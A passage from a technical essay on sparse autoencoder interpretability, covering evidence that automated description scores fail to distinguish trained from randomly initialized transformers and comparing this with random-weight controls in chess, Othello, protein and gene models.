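A harsher test used the 1-billion-parameter model and autoencoders with an expansion factor of 2 and k = 4, so they had few latents and very few active at a time. Explained variance fell clearly, but the auto-interpretability scores stayed close to those of the full-sized autoencoders. The score is evidently a poor guide to the quality of the autoencoder as well as to whether the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports interpretability of 0.87 for autoencoders constrained to random values and 0.90 for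 fully trained ones. The score does respond to some failures, though. When Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on only 1 million tokens, it was slightly lower in the earliest layers and then dropped sharply with depth.

### Reconstruction and loss recovered

Explained variance didn't separate trained from random networks well either. It was broadly similar for the two, but often far lower for the control. Reconstruction errors tended to rise from layer to layer in the control and to fall in the other four conditions.

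Heap and colleagues offer an explanation based on entropy. Among all distributions with a given mean and variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so it is in a sense the least structured. An autoencoder works by exploiting regularities, and Gaussian noise drawn fresh for every token offers very few. But a random network's input is ordinary text, in which the same few thousand words recur. Good reconstruction shows that the activations contain regularities, but those regularities can come from the text alone.

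A third standard measure, loss recovered, compares the network's predictions from reconstructed activations with its predictions when the activations are set to zero. It uses cross-entropy loss, which is lower for better predictions. The usual formula is

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

(The paper's wording describes the share of the loss that the reconstruction does not recover.) If a trained network has a normal loss of 2.0, a loss of 10.0 with zeros and a loss of 2.4 with the reconstruction, the loss recovered is 7.6/8.0, or 95%.

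The formula doesn't work for a random network, because there is no performance to recover. Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary gives a loss of about 10.8, and a random network does no better. Suppose its normal loss is 10.9 and its loss with zeros is 10.8. A reconstruction with a loss of 10.85 then recovers 50%, and a worse one with a loss of 11.0 recovers 200%. Both results are meaningless, because the denominator is close to zero and has the wrong sign. Heap and colleagues therefore treat the measure as valid only for the trained network, where the autoencoders performed about as well as others in the literature.

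Loss recovered therefore can't be compared with a random baseline the way AUROC can. A high value is also weak evidence that any single latent matches something the network computes, because loss recovered measures only how well the reconstruction as a whole keeps the information the network uses.

### How many tokens a latent responds to

Heap and colleagues suspected that the trained and random networks had different kinds of latents despite their similar scores. They expected the random networks' latents to depend on simple properties of the text, such as which word is present, and the trained networks to also have more abstract latents. They measured this with token distribution entropy.

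The calculation starts from the passages in which a latent fires most strongly, the same ones that the language model uses to write the description. For each token in the vocabulary, one adds up the latent's activation on that token and divides by the total over all tokens. This gives a share p for each token, and the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A latent that fires only on "vegetables" has a share of 1 for that token and 0 for every other. Since log₂ 1 = 0, its entropy is 0 bits. If a latent's activation is spread equally over four tokens, each has a share of 1/4, and log₂ (1/4) = −2, so the entropy is 4 × (1/4) × 2 = 2 bits. Uneven shares over four tokens give an entropy between these values. If one token has 70% of the activation and three others have 10% each, the entropy is about 1.36 bits, lower than for an equal spread because most of the activation is on one token.

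The published entropies are on a different scale. The control's latents fire on many different kinds of words, yet their entropies are only about 0.5. If the unit were bits, almost nine tenths of a latent's activation would be on one token. The paper gives no unit, and the values may be fractions of some maximum. Zero still means that all the activation is on a single token, and higher values still mean that it is spread more widely.

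The entropy separated the conditions where the scores had not. In the control, it was high at every layer. In the trained network, it rose with depth, so later latents responded to a wider variety of tokens. In the random networks, it stayed low and did not rise. The averages for the example latents from the largest model, eight for each half of the network, show how the two measures compare:

| Condition | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
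|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the later layers, the trained network's latents are spread over far more tokens than those of any random network. They also score lower, which agrees with the paper's remark that the largest trained model seems to do worse in its later layers. With eight latents per cell, the AUROC gaps are only suggestive, but they are what one would expect if training replaces simple latents with more abstract ones, which are harder to describe. A researcher who used the score to judge which network had learned more could easily pick the random one. Bricken's median score in 2023 would have led to the same mistake.

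Entropy alone would also be misleading. In the later layers, the trained network and the control have the same average entropy, because latents that follow an abstract pattern and latents that follow no pattern both fire on many different tokens. Telling these two kinds of latent apart requires the score.

Heap and colleagues therefore plotted entropy and score against each other for individual latents of the largest model. The control's latents had high entropy and low scores, with no visible relation between the two. In the random networks, the score fell as entropy rose, so a latent was easy to describe only if it fired on few different tokens. The trained network showed a weaker version of the same trend, but it also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, which the random networks lacked. These latents fire on many different tokens, and a short description still predicts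 where they fire.

The listed examples fit this. Nine of the trained network's 16 latents have an entropy above 0.4, and four of those nine score above 0.8. Among the 48 latents from the three random networks, the highest entropy is 0.37, and that latent scores 0.66.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of abstractness because it doesn't capture how a latent depends on context. In their one-layer network, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for one token in one kind of context, such as "the" in mathematical writing. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to "the" in different settings. Each of these has near-zero entropy, as would a latent that fires on every "the", even though the network has to use the surrounding text to tell the settings apart. Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that a latent is simple, and the measure probably understates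 how much the trained networks differ from the random ones.

### A latent from each kind of network

Latent 100102 at layer 16 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model has an entropy of 0.414. Llama described it as numbers used as identifiers or reference values in formal documents and technical texts. Its top passages include a tourist office at Seepromenade 5 in Austria, a swimming pool at Hallenbadweg 4 in Switzerland and a company registered at Largo Augusto 8 in Milan. The latent seems to respond to house numbers in European addresses, which requires some context, since the same digits also occur in dates, prices and page numbers. Llama's description doesn't mention addresses, yet it has a very high fuzzing score of 0.957.

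In the same model with its weights and embeddings re-randomized, latent 10092 at layer 24 has an entropy of 0.000 and a score of 0.960. It is described as firing on the word "vegetables", and it does so in passages about dieting, gourmet food and growing herbs at home. This description is more accurate than the one for house numbers, even though the network is untrained.

The two latents score equally well, but only the first could be evidence of what the network learned. A researcher would still have to check that the network uses it.

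Some of the random networks' latents respond to several unrelated tokens and still score well. One, at layer 12 of the fully re-randomized network, scores 0.915. Its description lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", followed by an attempt to explain what they have in common. The scorer can ignore the explanation and look for the listed words.

A latent in layer 16 of the same network is stranger. Its description, "Polite expressions of gratitude", scores 0.946, but its top passages share only the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". Perhaps the latent also fires on thank-yous at lower strengths, which the top passages would not show. Either way, someone who saw only the description and score would have no reason to suspect that the latent responds most strongly to a word fragment.

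### An output that changes and a score that does not

These results resemble the 2018 saliency map tests, but the failure is different. Guided backpropagation is a fixed procedure, and its output barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights.

Heap and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each version of each network, so nothing forced the dictionaries to resemble each other. At layer 8 of the largest model, latent 10092 fires on "you" in the trained network's dictionary and on "hawk", as in "hawks" and "hawkers", in the step-0 network's dictionary. Latent numbers are arbitrary labels, so there was no reason to expect these two to match. The dictionaries changed completely when the network's weights changed, but the score that researchers use to summarize them stayed the same.

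If a method's output doesn't depend on the network, at least for a given task, a better score won't help, because the output doesn't contain the information the researcher wants. If only the score is insensitive, the output may still contain it. The trained network's dictionary includes the latent for house numbers, for example, but an average AUROC would not have shown that this latent differs in kind from the one for "vegetables". In that case, researchers can measure something else, such as entropy together with the score, or a latent's effect on the network's output.

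An insensitive score is also a problem because, unlike saliency maps, dictionaries cannot be compared directly. Researchers can compare two saliency maps of the same photograph pixel by pixel, but each version of the network has its own activation space, and the direction for "vegetables" in one may point anywhere in the other. Researchers therefore have to compare summaries of the dictionaries, and an insensitive summary can miss differences between them.

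### A narrower claim, and a reply

Heap and colleagues first published their results in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They wrote in the abstract that random and trained transformers produce "similarly interpretable SAE latents". A revised version appeared in January 2026, and ICLR 2026 accepted it under a new title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

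The evidence supports the second title's claim about the metrics, but not the first title's claim about the method and what it finds. The abstract of the ICLR version also limits the result to "many settings" and calls the usual metrics "useful but insufficient proxies". Even the new title is slightly too broad if entropy counts as an automated metric, since the paper's entropy results do distinguish trained from untrained networks.

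Other interpretability researchers replied that the result was less damaging than the first title suggested. They pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, because "fires on this token" fully explains them. Random networks have plenty of these latents, so their scores are bound to be high. The critics pointed to latents in trained networks that they did not expect in a random one, particularly positional latents, which respond to a token's position in the text whatever the token is, and latents that depend on several tokens together. They also noted that Bricken and colleagues had already made the comparison in 2023.

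Much of this agrees with the revised paper. The entropy result and the scatter plot are systematic evidence for the critics' point that the random networks' latents mostly respond to single tokens. The claim about several tokens needs qualifying, because random networks do have latents that fire on more than one token, as "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog" show. They seem to lack latents whose tokens belong together, or that combine neighbouring words into something new. Bricken and colleagues also saw latents in the shuffled network that fired within recognizable kinds of text such as code, so a latent's preference for one context does not prove learning either.

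The claim about positional latents is plausible, but the critics did not support it by searching a random network's dictionary. The control's examples offer a hint in its favour. At layer 28, all ten passages shown for two of the control's latents come from the very start of a text. The words are noise in this condition, but the layers are trained, so they may still respond to position when the input has no other structure. Whether positional latents appear in a random network could also depend on the architecture. Some transformers add a vector for each position directly to the embedding, and random layers could pass that along just as they pass along the identity of a token. Pythia brings in position only within attention, which makes positional latents less likely to appear without training.

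Despite this reply, the average score is not evidence of learning, because a network that scores a mean AUROC of 0.85 after training would have reached the same score with random weights. Researchers had a similar warning in 2023 but kept using such scores without a random baseline. Heap and colleagues recommend making that baseline routine. Running it takes as much compute as the original experiment. Each condition took about 70 hours on a single high-end graphics processor for the largest Pythia model and about one hour for the smallest.

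Neither the paper nor the reply explains how "vegetables" can still have its own recognizable direction after 24 random layers. Heap and colleagues used toy models to explore whether random layers preserve sparse structure already present in the text or add to it, but did not settle the question.

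## Why an untrained transformer yields readable latents

The residual stream is a running total, which makes a latent for "vegetables" at layer 24 of a random network less surprising. After 24 layers, the vector at each position is still the token's embedding plus 24 layer outputs, and the embedding is the same every time the word occurs.

### What survives the random layers

Part of each layer's output is also the same every time a given token appears. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced these models, describes how attention and the MLP work in parallel within each layer. The first layer's MLP therefore takes only the token's own embedding as input, and its output for "vegetables" never varies. Later layers also receive information that attention has brought in from other tokens, so their outputs depend on the passage. The stream at "vegetables"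 is thus a fixed vector for the word plus a part that changes with context, and an autoencoder can find the fixed vector as long as the changing part isn't large enough to obscure it.

The random embeddings of different words are also nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√d, which is 0.044 in the smallest Pythia model (512 dimensions) and 0.016 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model (4,096 dimensions). A latent that points along one embedding therefore activates only weakly on the others, and a TopK autoencoder discards weak activations.

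If the residual stream carries the word's identity, latents should be less readable where the embedding doesn't reach directly. An informal experiment on the smallest Pythia model fits this. The researchers randomized the weights and trained autoencoders on the MLPs. Most latents fired on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones fired on a single token, such as "man". When they kept the trained embeddings, the most interesting ones fired on a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making". This is weak evidence, because the researchers judged the latents by eye and their method may have differed from Heap and colleagues' in other ways.

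In trained networks, too, autoencoders devote many latents to single tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. They estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. At layer 8, 76% of the latents fired on at least one token presented with no text before it.

They suggest two causes. First, the last few tokens nearly determine the activation, even in deep layers. When they cut the input to its last three tokens, the activation usually stayed close to the original. Second, short sequences are very unevenly distributed in text, and some occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one. The loss sums squared error over every occurrence, so a latent for "the" reduces it far more often than a latent for a rare pattern spanning a whole paragraph.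 In their account, the most common tokens get their own latents and rarer tokens share one with similar tokens. The autoencoders did reconstruct frequent tokens more accurately, and with fewer active latents.

Neither cause depends on what the network has learned. The uneven distribution is a property of the text, and random attention has not been trained to pick out a particular distant word.

Dooms and Wilhelm tested their account by giving the autoencoder a lookup table with one stored vector per token:

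x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

Here t is the current token, and its stored vector starts out as the activation that the token produces without context. The dictionary has to explain only how the activation differs from that vector. These autoencoders matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents, and fewer than 5% of their latents fired on any single token. In a blind rating of 20 latents from each autoencoder, average complexity for the TopK version rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary because the sample is small.

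The same table would make a good test on a random network. If token identity fully explains the readable latents, few of them should remain once the table accounts for it.

### Dictionary size and vocabulary size

Heap and colleagues found that scores rose with model size in every condition except the control. Their dictionaries also grew with the model, because each had 64 latents per dimension. Pythia's vocabulary stayed at roughly 50,000 tokens:

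| Pythia model | Dimensions | Latents | Latents per vocabulary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 | 32,768 | 0.7 |
| 160 million | 768 | 49,152 | 1.0 |
| 410 million | 1,024 | 65,536 | 1.3 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 131,072 | 2.6 |
| 6.9 billion | 4,096 | 262,144 | 5.2 |

The larger dictionaries may score better because they have enough latents for every token to get its own, while in the smallest, tokens have to share latents. Dooms and Wilhelm saw something similar on GPT-2, where each latent responded strongly to fewer tokens as the dictionary grew. This explanation is untested for random networks.

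Other results count against the simplest form of this explanation. In the harsher test on the 1-billion-parameter model, the dictionary had only 4,096 latents, about one for every 12 tokens in the vocabulary, yet its scores stayed close to those of the full-sized dictionary. A few thousand common tokens make up most of any text, so even a small dictionary can cover most of its input. The trend with model size might instead come from the wider residual stream in larger models, which keeps token vectors further apart. Separating the effects of dictionary size and width would require testing a range of dictionary sizes at each width.

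The main autoencoders also keep 32 latents active at every position, so one latent for the current word can't be the whole code. Some latents may describe the context. Others may be shared between unrelated words, so that the combination of active latents identifies the word. Such sharing would explain latents like the one for "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog".

### Multiplying by a matrix preserves a sparse code

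Heap and colleagues give a more general reason why structure in the input would survive. Suppose an input vector x is already in superposition, with some noise added:

x = Dz + n

The columns of D are the directions, z is a long list of strengths that are mostly near zero, and n is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. Now multiply by any weight matrix W:

Wx = (WD)z + Wn

The result has the same form. Its directions are the columns of WD and its noise has covariance WΣWᵀ. The strengths z are unchanged, so the same features are active before and after the multiplication.

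For example, suppose three features in two dimensions have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If only the second is active, at strength 3, then x = (0, 3). Multiplying by a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 1) changes the three directions to (2, −1), (1, 1) and (−3, 0), and changes x to (3, 3), which is 3 times the new second direction. An autoencoder trained on the new vectors could recover the same sparse code with a different dictionary.

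This derivation holds for an untrained W as long as W keeps the directions distinguishable. If W shrinks one dimension almost to zero, features that differed mainly along that dimension become hard to separate.

Token embeddings fit the formula exactly. If z has a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and D is the embedding matrix, then x = Dz with no noise. The input to a transformer is therefore as sparse as possible, with one active feature out of about 50,000 in at most a few thousand dimensions, even if the embeddings are random. In the control, each occurrence of a token gets a new vector, so an autoencoder has no fixed D to recover.

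A transformer layer also contains nonlinear steps, which the derivation leaves out. Heap and colleagues illustrate their effect with a small example. They drew 10,000 samples of three sparse features, compressed them into two dimensions and passed them through a random MLP. When plotted, the inputs lay mostly along three arms, one for each feature. The outputs still formed arms, but with fewer points between them, so the MLP seemed to have sharpened the structure.

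### Do random layers make activations sparser?

The sharper arms raise the possibility that random layers create sparse structure of their own. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 known directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active in each sample. With a suitable sparsity penalty, an autoencoder recovered the known directions almost perfectly. The team then passed the samples through a random two-layer MLP and trained new autoencoders on the outputs.

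The true directions of the outputs are unknown, so they measured sparse structure indirectly. They varied the sparsity penalty and plotted explained variance against sparsity. An autoencoder can explain more variance with little latent activity when the data have more sparse structure. For comparison, they repeated the procedure on Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation.

The artificial data allowed far sparser reconstructions than the noise did before the MLP, but only slightly sparser ones after it. Heap and colleagues infer that a random MLP's outputs are fairly sparse whatever the input, so some of the structure an autoencoder finds may come from the random layers.

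They repeated the test on the embeddings of the Pythia models and on GloVe vectors, which are word vectors learned from how often words occur together. The GloVe vectors were easier to reconstruct sparsely than matching Gaussian noise, but the margin was smaller than for the artificial data. Passing the vectors and the noise through the random MLP made both easier to reconstruct sparsely. This experiment used a single random seed.

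Heap and colleagues found some support for both preservation and sparsification, and left open which one dominates in a real transformer. The evidence favours preservation as the explanation for readable latents. These experiments measure how efficiently an autoencoder can encode the data, and an efficient code need not mean anything to a reader. When the input is Gaussian noise, the latents of the output have nothing to refer to, however sparse they are. Sparsification could therefore help explain why reconstruction works on random networks, but not why a latent responds to "vegetables".

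The word-vector test also leaves out repetition. Each word vector appears equally often in its training data, whereas in text a few words recur constantly. Heap and colleagues trained their main autoencoders on 100 million tokens, so each word or fragment in the vocabulary occurred about 2,000 times on average. If Dooms and Wilhelm are right, this repetition is a large part of why single-token latents form.

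The control supports the same conclusion, but its layers are trained, so it doesn't test what random layers do to noise. Testing that would require a sixth condition, with random layers and a new random vector for every occurrence of a token. If those activations were easy to reconstruct but the latents scored at chance, the random layers would explain the good reconstruction, and the untrained transformer's readable latents would be due to the words in its input.

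### What random layers can compute

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, showed that random layers can do much more than pass information along, given suitable inputs. They froze a transformer's layers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding. If the network then solves a task, the random layers must already have been able to do the computation, given a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs.

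They used two-layer networks and four tasks. In modular addition, the network adds two numbers and wraps around at 199, so 150 + 100 gives 51. In needle-in-a-haystack, it reads a sequence such as "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b" and must return the value that followed the earlier "b", which is 2. The other tasks are adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether parentheses balance. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts:

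| Task | Random layers, 1,024 dimensions | Random layers, 16 dimensions | Fully trained, 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 1.3% | 100.0% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 100.0% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100.0% | 26.6% | 100.0% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The random layers must be wide enough to work, as the collapse at 16 dimensions shows. Zhong and Andreas attribute this to what they call subspace selection, in which training places the embeddings in a small set of directions where the random layers happen to perform the right computation. A wide network has many more such sets. On modular addition, ten directions captured 64% of the variation in the activations after the first random layer, compared with 21% in the fully trained network.

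The random layers did poorly on tasks that need a lot of stored information. On a task of memorizing arbitrary associations, the random network learned 4.5% of them and the fully trained one learned 81%. On simple children's stories, a random network with about 10 million trainable parameters reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for the fully trained models. In perplexity, that is like choosing among 14 equally likely tokens instead of about 4. A fully trained model with only about 0.7 million parameters did about as well as the random network. The random network still wrote mostly grammatical sentences that kept to the subject of the story.

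These results don't explain the readable latents, because Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings to suit the random layers, while Heap and colleagues did not train their random networks. One version of those networks had trained embeddings, but they came from a network with different layers. The results do affect the choice of null model. If a researcher randomizes the layers and then retrains the embeddings, the network can learn a great deal, so it no longer shows what a method finds without learning.

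### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Even with untrained embeddings, a random network performs a simple computation. It gives each word its own direction and keeps that direction recoverable through the layers. A dictionary with a latent for "vegetables" may describe this computation correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat that description as evidence of learning.

A 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguishes features of the activations, which capture statistical patterns in a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. It argues that methods that examine one layer's activations in isolation, such as standard sparse autoencoders, are likely to find features of the activations.

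Suppose a network receives pairs (x, y) on the curve y = x², but only computes x + y, without using the relation between them. The activations still trace a curve, and an autoencoder can divide that curve into segments and give each a latent. The latents describe the data accurately, but the network doesn't use the segments. A random network is an extreme case because it has had no chance to learn to use any pattern in the text.

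The problem also arises when the network uses the information. In another of the post's examples, a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four latents will assign one to each combination, because then only one latent is active at a time. With separate latents for colour and shape, two would be active. The sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations, although separate latents would match the network's computation. That layer's activations alone don't show whether later layers use the combinations or read colour and shape separately.

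Several replies defended the study of activations. One commenter argued that a dictionary can be useful even if it breaks the features down differently from the network, because we may be able to learn from the later layers how the pieces fit together. Apollo answered that the same argument would justify stopping at individual neurons, which represent the activations with no error, and that working out from the later layers how the pieces combine is the decomposition's job. The commenter agreed that the point about neurons was fair, but replied that we still learn much more from a latent for "red square" than from a list of neurons, since the goal is to translate the network's computation into human terms. The commenter added that summing the downstream effects of "red square" and "red circle" should also give the effect of "red".

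Another reply pointed out that one cannot tell from the weights alone whether a network is safe. If a classifier separates A from B, one has to look at the data to learn what A and B are. This seems right, so structure in the data is not just contamination to be removed, and the dispute is over what a latent is evidence for.

The Apollo researchers also conceded that their argument is not a proof. Their examples are hypothetical, and the size of the problem in real language models has to be measured. There is reason to expect it to be smaller in trained networks than in random ones. A network that learns to predict the next word benefits from using many of the regularities in text, so its features should overlap with those of the data. In a random network, only the architecture can produce such an overlap.

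Looking at several layers together doesn't necessarily solve the problem. One commenter gave the example of an MLP that only rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve. The rotation preserves the curve, so a dictionary trained on the activations before and after it would find matching segments on both sides. The Apollo researchers agreed. The rotation is an instance of the matrix W in the derivation by Heap and colleagues, and any W that keeps the directions apart would have the same effect.

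A more promising suggestion from the replies was to change a latent's activation and check whether the output changes as expected. An effect on the output isn't enough to show learning, because later layers in a random network also respond to the direction for "vegetables", and changing it alters the output in some arbitrary way. Even a sensible effect may not mean that later layers use the latent as a unit. If a network processes colour and shape separately, changing "red square" to "blue square" will still have the predicted effect, although no later layer uses either combination as a unit.

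## Measurements that separate trained networks from random ones

Several studies with random-weight controls found large gaps between trained and random networks, and none of them relied on descriptions written by a language model.

### Latents checked against a game board

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on two small transformers that predict the next move in a game. One learned from 16 million human chess games, and the other from 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. Each network has eight layers and 512 dimensions.

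The training text lists only the moves, so a network has to combine information from many earlier moves to track a knight on f3. Probes had already recovered the positions of the pieces from both trained networks. The rules of the game determine the correct board at every point, so researchers can check a latent against it.

The facts in this study are yes-or-no properties, such as whether a white knight stands on f3. Chess has 768 of them (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128. Karvonen and colleagues compared them with the latents of autoencoders trained on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

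Coverage measures how well single latents match single properties. A latent counts as on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. The match is an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a latent's firings for which a property holds, and recall is the share of the property's occurrences on which the latent fires. If a latent fires in 10 positions, 8 of which have a white knight on f3, and 20 positions in the sample have a white knight there, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4. F1, their harmonic mean, is about 0.53. Coverage is the highest F1 that any latent reaches for a property, averaged over all properties.

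Board reconstruction tests whether the latents together give the whole board. Using 1,000 games, the researchers listed the properties that each latent indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. In 1,000 other games, they predicted a property whenever a latent on its list was on, and calculated F1 for the predicted board. The table gives the best scores for each kind of network, with linear probes for comparison:

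| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction separates the networks far better than coverage does, partly because coverage rewards latents that carry no information. Halfway through an Othello game, about 17 of the 64 squares hold a black disc. For a typical square, a latent that was always on would have a precision of about 0.27 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of roughly 0.4. This makes the trained network's coverage of 0.52 less impressive than it looks. An always-on latent can't contribute to reconstruction, because its precision is too low.

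The random network's reconstruction scores are about what the current token alone would give. Karvonen and colleagues took activations only from the token just before white's move. In Othello, this token identifies the square where black has just placed a disc, so a latent for that token predicts one disc correctly. If the board holds n discs, one correct prediction and no wrong ones give an F1 of 2/(n + 1), which averages about 0.085 over black's 30 moves. The random network scored 0.08. In chess notation, white's move follows a move number and a full stop, which don't identify a square, and the random network scored 0.01. The close match in Othello may be partly luck, but it is consistent with the single-token latents in random language models.

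The board measures also detected a difference between autoencoders that the usual measures missed. When the dictionary doubled from 4,096 to 8,192 latents, the board scores improved, while sparsity and the fraction of loss recovered stayed about the same. The weakness is that researchers choose the properties, so a latent that tracks something they didn't list doesn't raise the scores.

### Whether games differ from language

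Heap and colleagues suggest that the gap appears in board games because game data differ so much from language. Concepts in language tend to be sparse (the word "serendipitous" seldom occurs), and this sparsity corresponds to meaning. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare. An autoencoder that recovers sparse structure from the input would therefore find meaningful latents in text even when the network is untrained, but not in games.

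*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionary features are far denser in an Othello network than in language models, and that the average number of active latents in the Othello network's late MLPs is close to its width of 128.

But the two studies also measured different things. The board scores don't use descriptions, and a random chess network may well have latents for "Nf3" that a language model could easily describe. Karvonen and colleagues note that even in their trained networks, many latents reflect surface properties such as the presence of a certain token. "Serendipitous" is also a single word, so even a random language model could have a latent for it. A rare concept that no single token identifies would be a better test of Heap and colleagues' explanation.

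### A protein model with shuffled weights

A protein language model reads a protein as a string of amino acids, which come in 20 common types, and learns to fill in hidden amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders with 10,240 latents on each of the six layers of ESM-2-8M, which has 320 dimensions. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein annotations that marks features such as binding sites and zinc fingers.

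Simon and Zou modified the F1 score because annotations often cover much longer stretches than latents do. They calculated recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the latent fires correctly anywhere inside it. For example, one latent fires on two particular positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. All its firings are correct, but its ordinary recall is only 0.011, so its ordinary F1 is about 0.02. It found all 45 of these domains in the test set, so its per-domain recall is 1.

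A latent counted as matching a concept if its F1 score for that concept exceeded 0.5 on each of two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. In the trained network, up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 individual neurons per layer matched one, covering 15 concepts.

For the control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each weight matrix and bias of ESM-2, recalculated the activations and trained new autoencoders. None of the shuffled network's latents matched any of the biological concepts, but hundreds corresponded closely to individual amino acids. The search slightly favored the trained network, because Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders per layer for it and tried six settings per layer for the shuffled one. That difference can't plausibly explain why the trained network had thousands of matches and the shuffled one had none.

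The result is also stronger than the lenient recall rule might suggest. A latent that fires on every glycine would fire in every domain that contains one, so its recall could be close to 1 for many concepts. With a recall of 1, F1 exceeds 0.5 only if precision exceeds one third. To reach that precision, more than a third of all glycines would have to lie inside one kind of annotated region, and glycine is too common for that.

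This is evidence against the idea that only dense concepts produce a gap. Many of the annotated features are rare, like unusual words, but the shuffled network had no latents for them. Unlike the word "serendipitous", they can't be recognized without the surrounding sequence.

Simon and Zou also had a language model describe 1,200 of the trained network's latents and predict how strongly each would fire on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. The accuracy of a latent's description had a correlation of only 0.11 with its match to Swiss-Prot concepts. The two scores evidently measure different qualities, so a gap between trained and random networks on one does not guarantee a gap on the other.

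An intervention gave some evidence that the network uses context-dependent latents. Three latents fire on the glycines in collagen-like regions, where every third amino acid is a glycine. When Simon and Zou increased these latents on a single glycine, the network became more likely to predict glycine three positions later. Latents for glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers changed them. These tests covered only a few sequences and don't extend to most of the matched concepts.

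### Matches in other biological models

Random-weight controls like this one appear to be rare in later work on scientific models, but researchers have reused the F1 method. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied it to two sizes of ESM-2. The best autoencoders on the 3-billion-parameter model matched 233 of 476 concepts, while two on the 8-million-parameter model matched 72 and 95. The difference was largest for protein domains, where the larger model covered 76% and the smaller at most 28%.

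Larger models presumably learn more about proteins, so a rise with size is expected. But the rise alone doesn't show learning, because description scores for random Pythia models also rose with size. Simon and Zou's result of zero makes a similar rise unlikely for randomized protein models, though they tested only the small model. Testing a shuffled version of the 3-billion-parameter model would settle whether the rise comes from learning.

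*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to HyenaDNA, a network trained on the human genome, and compared the autoencoders' latents with known sites where proteins bind to DNA. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied Geneformer, which treats the genes active in a cell as a sequence of tokens. Of the 82,525 latents that ever fired, 52.4% had a statistically significant association with at least one entry in five biological databases.

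That percentage is hard to interpret without a random network for comparison. The significance test checks whether a latent's genes overlap with a known group more than randomly selected genes would. Genes that work together also tend to be active in the same cells, so some of the overlap could come from the cell data. Running the same pipeline on a Geneformer with shuffled weights would show how much.

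### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

No database lists the concepts in ordinary text the way Swiss-Prot lists the parts of proteins. Another option is to measure something about the network's computation. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, developed a method that does this for the MLP in a transformer layer, and then ran a random-weight control. (Three of the four researchers on the paper also worked on the study by Heap and colleagues.)

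The method trains two TopK autoencoders together, one on the vectors x that enter the MLP and one on the vectors y that leave it. One can then describe the MLP as a function from input latents to output latents. This function decodes the active input latents into a vector, runs that vector through the MLP and encodes the result with the second autoencoder.

The Jacobian of this function is a table of slopes:

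J_ij = ∂(output latent i) / ∂(input latent j)

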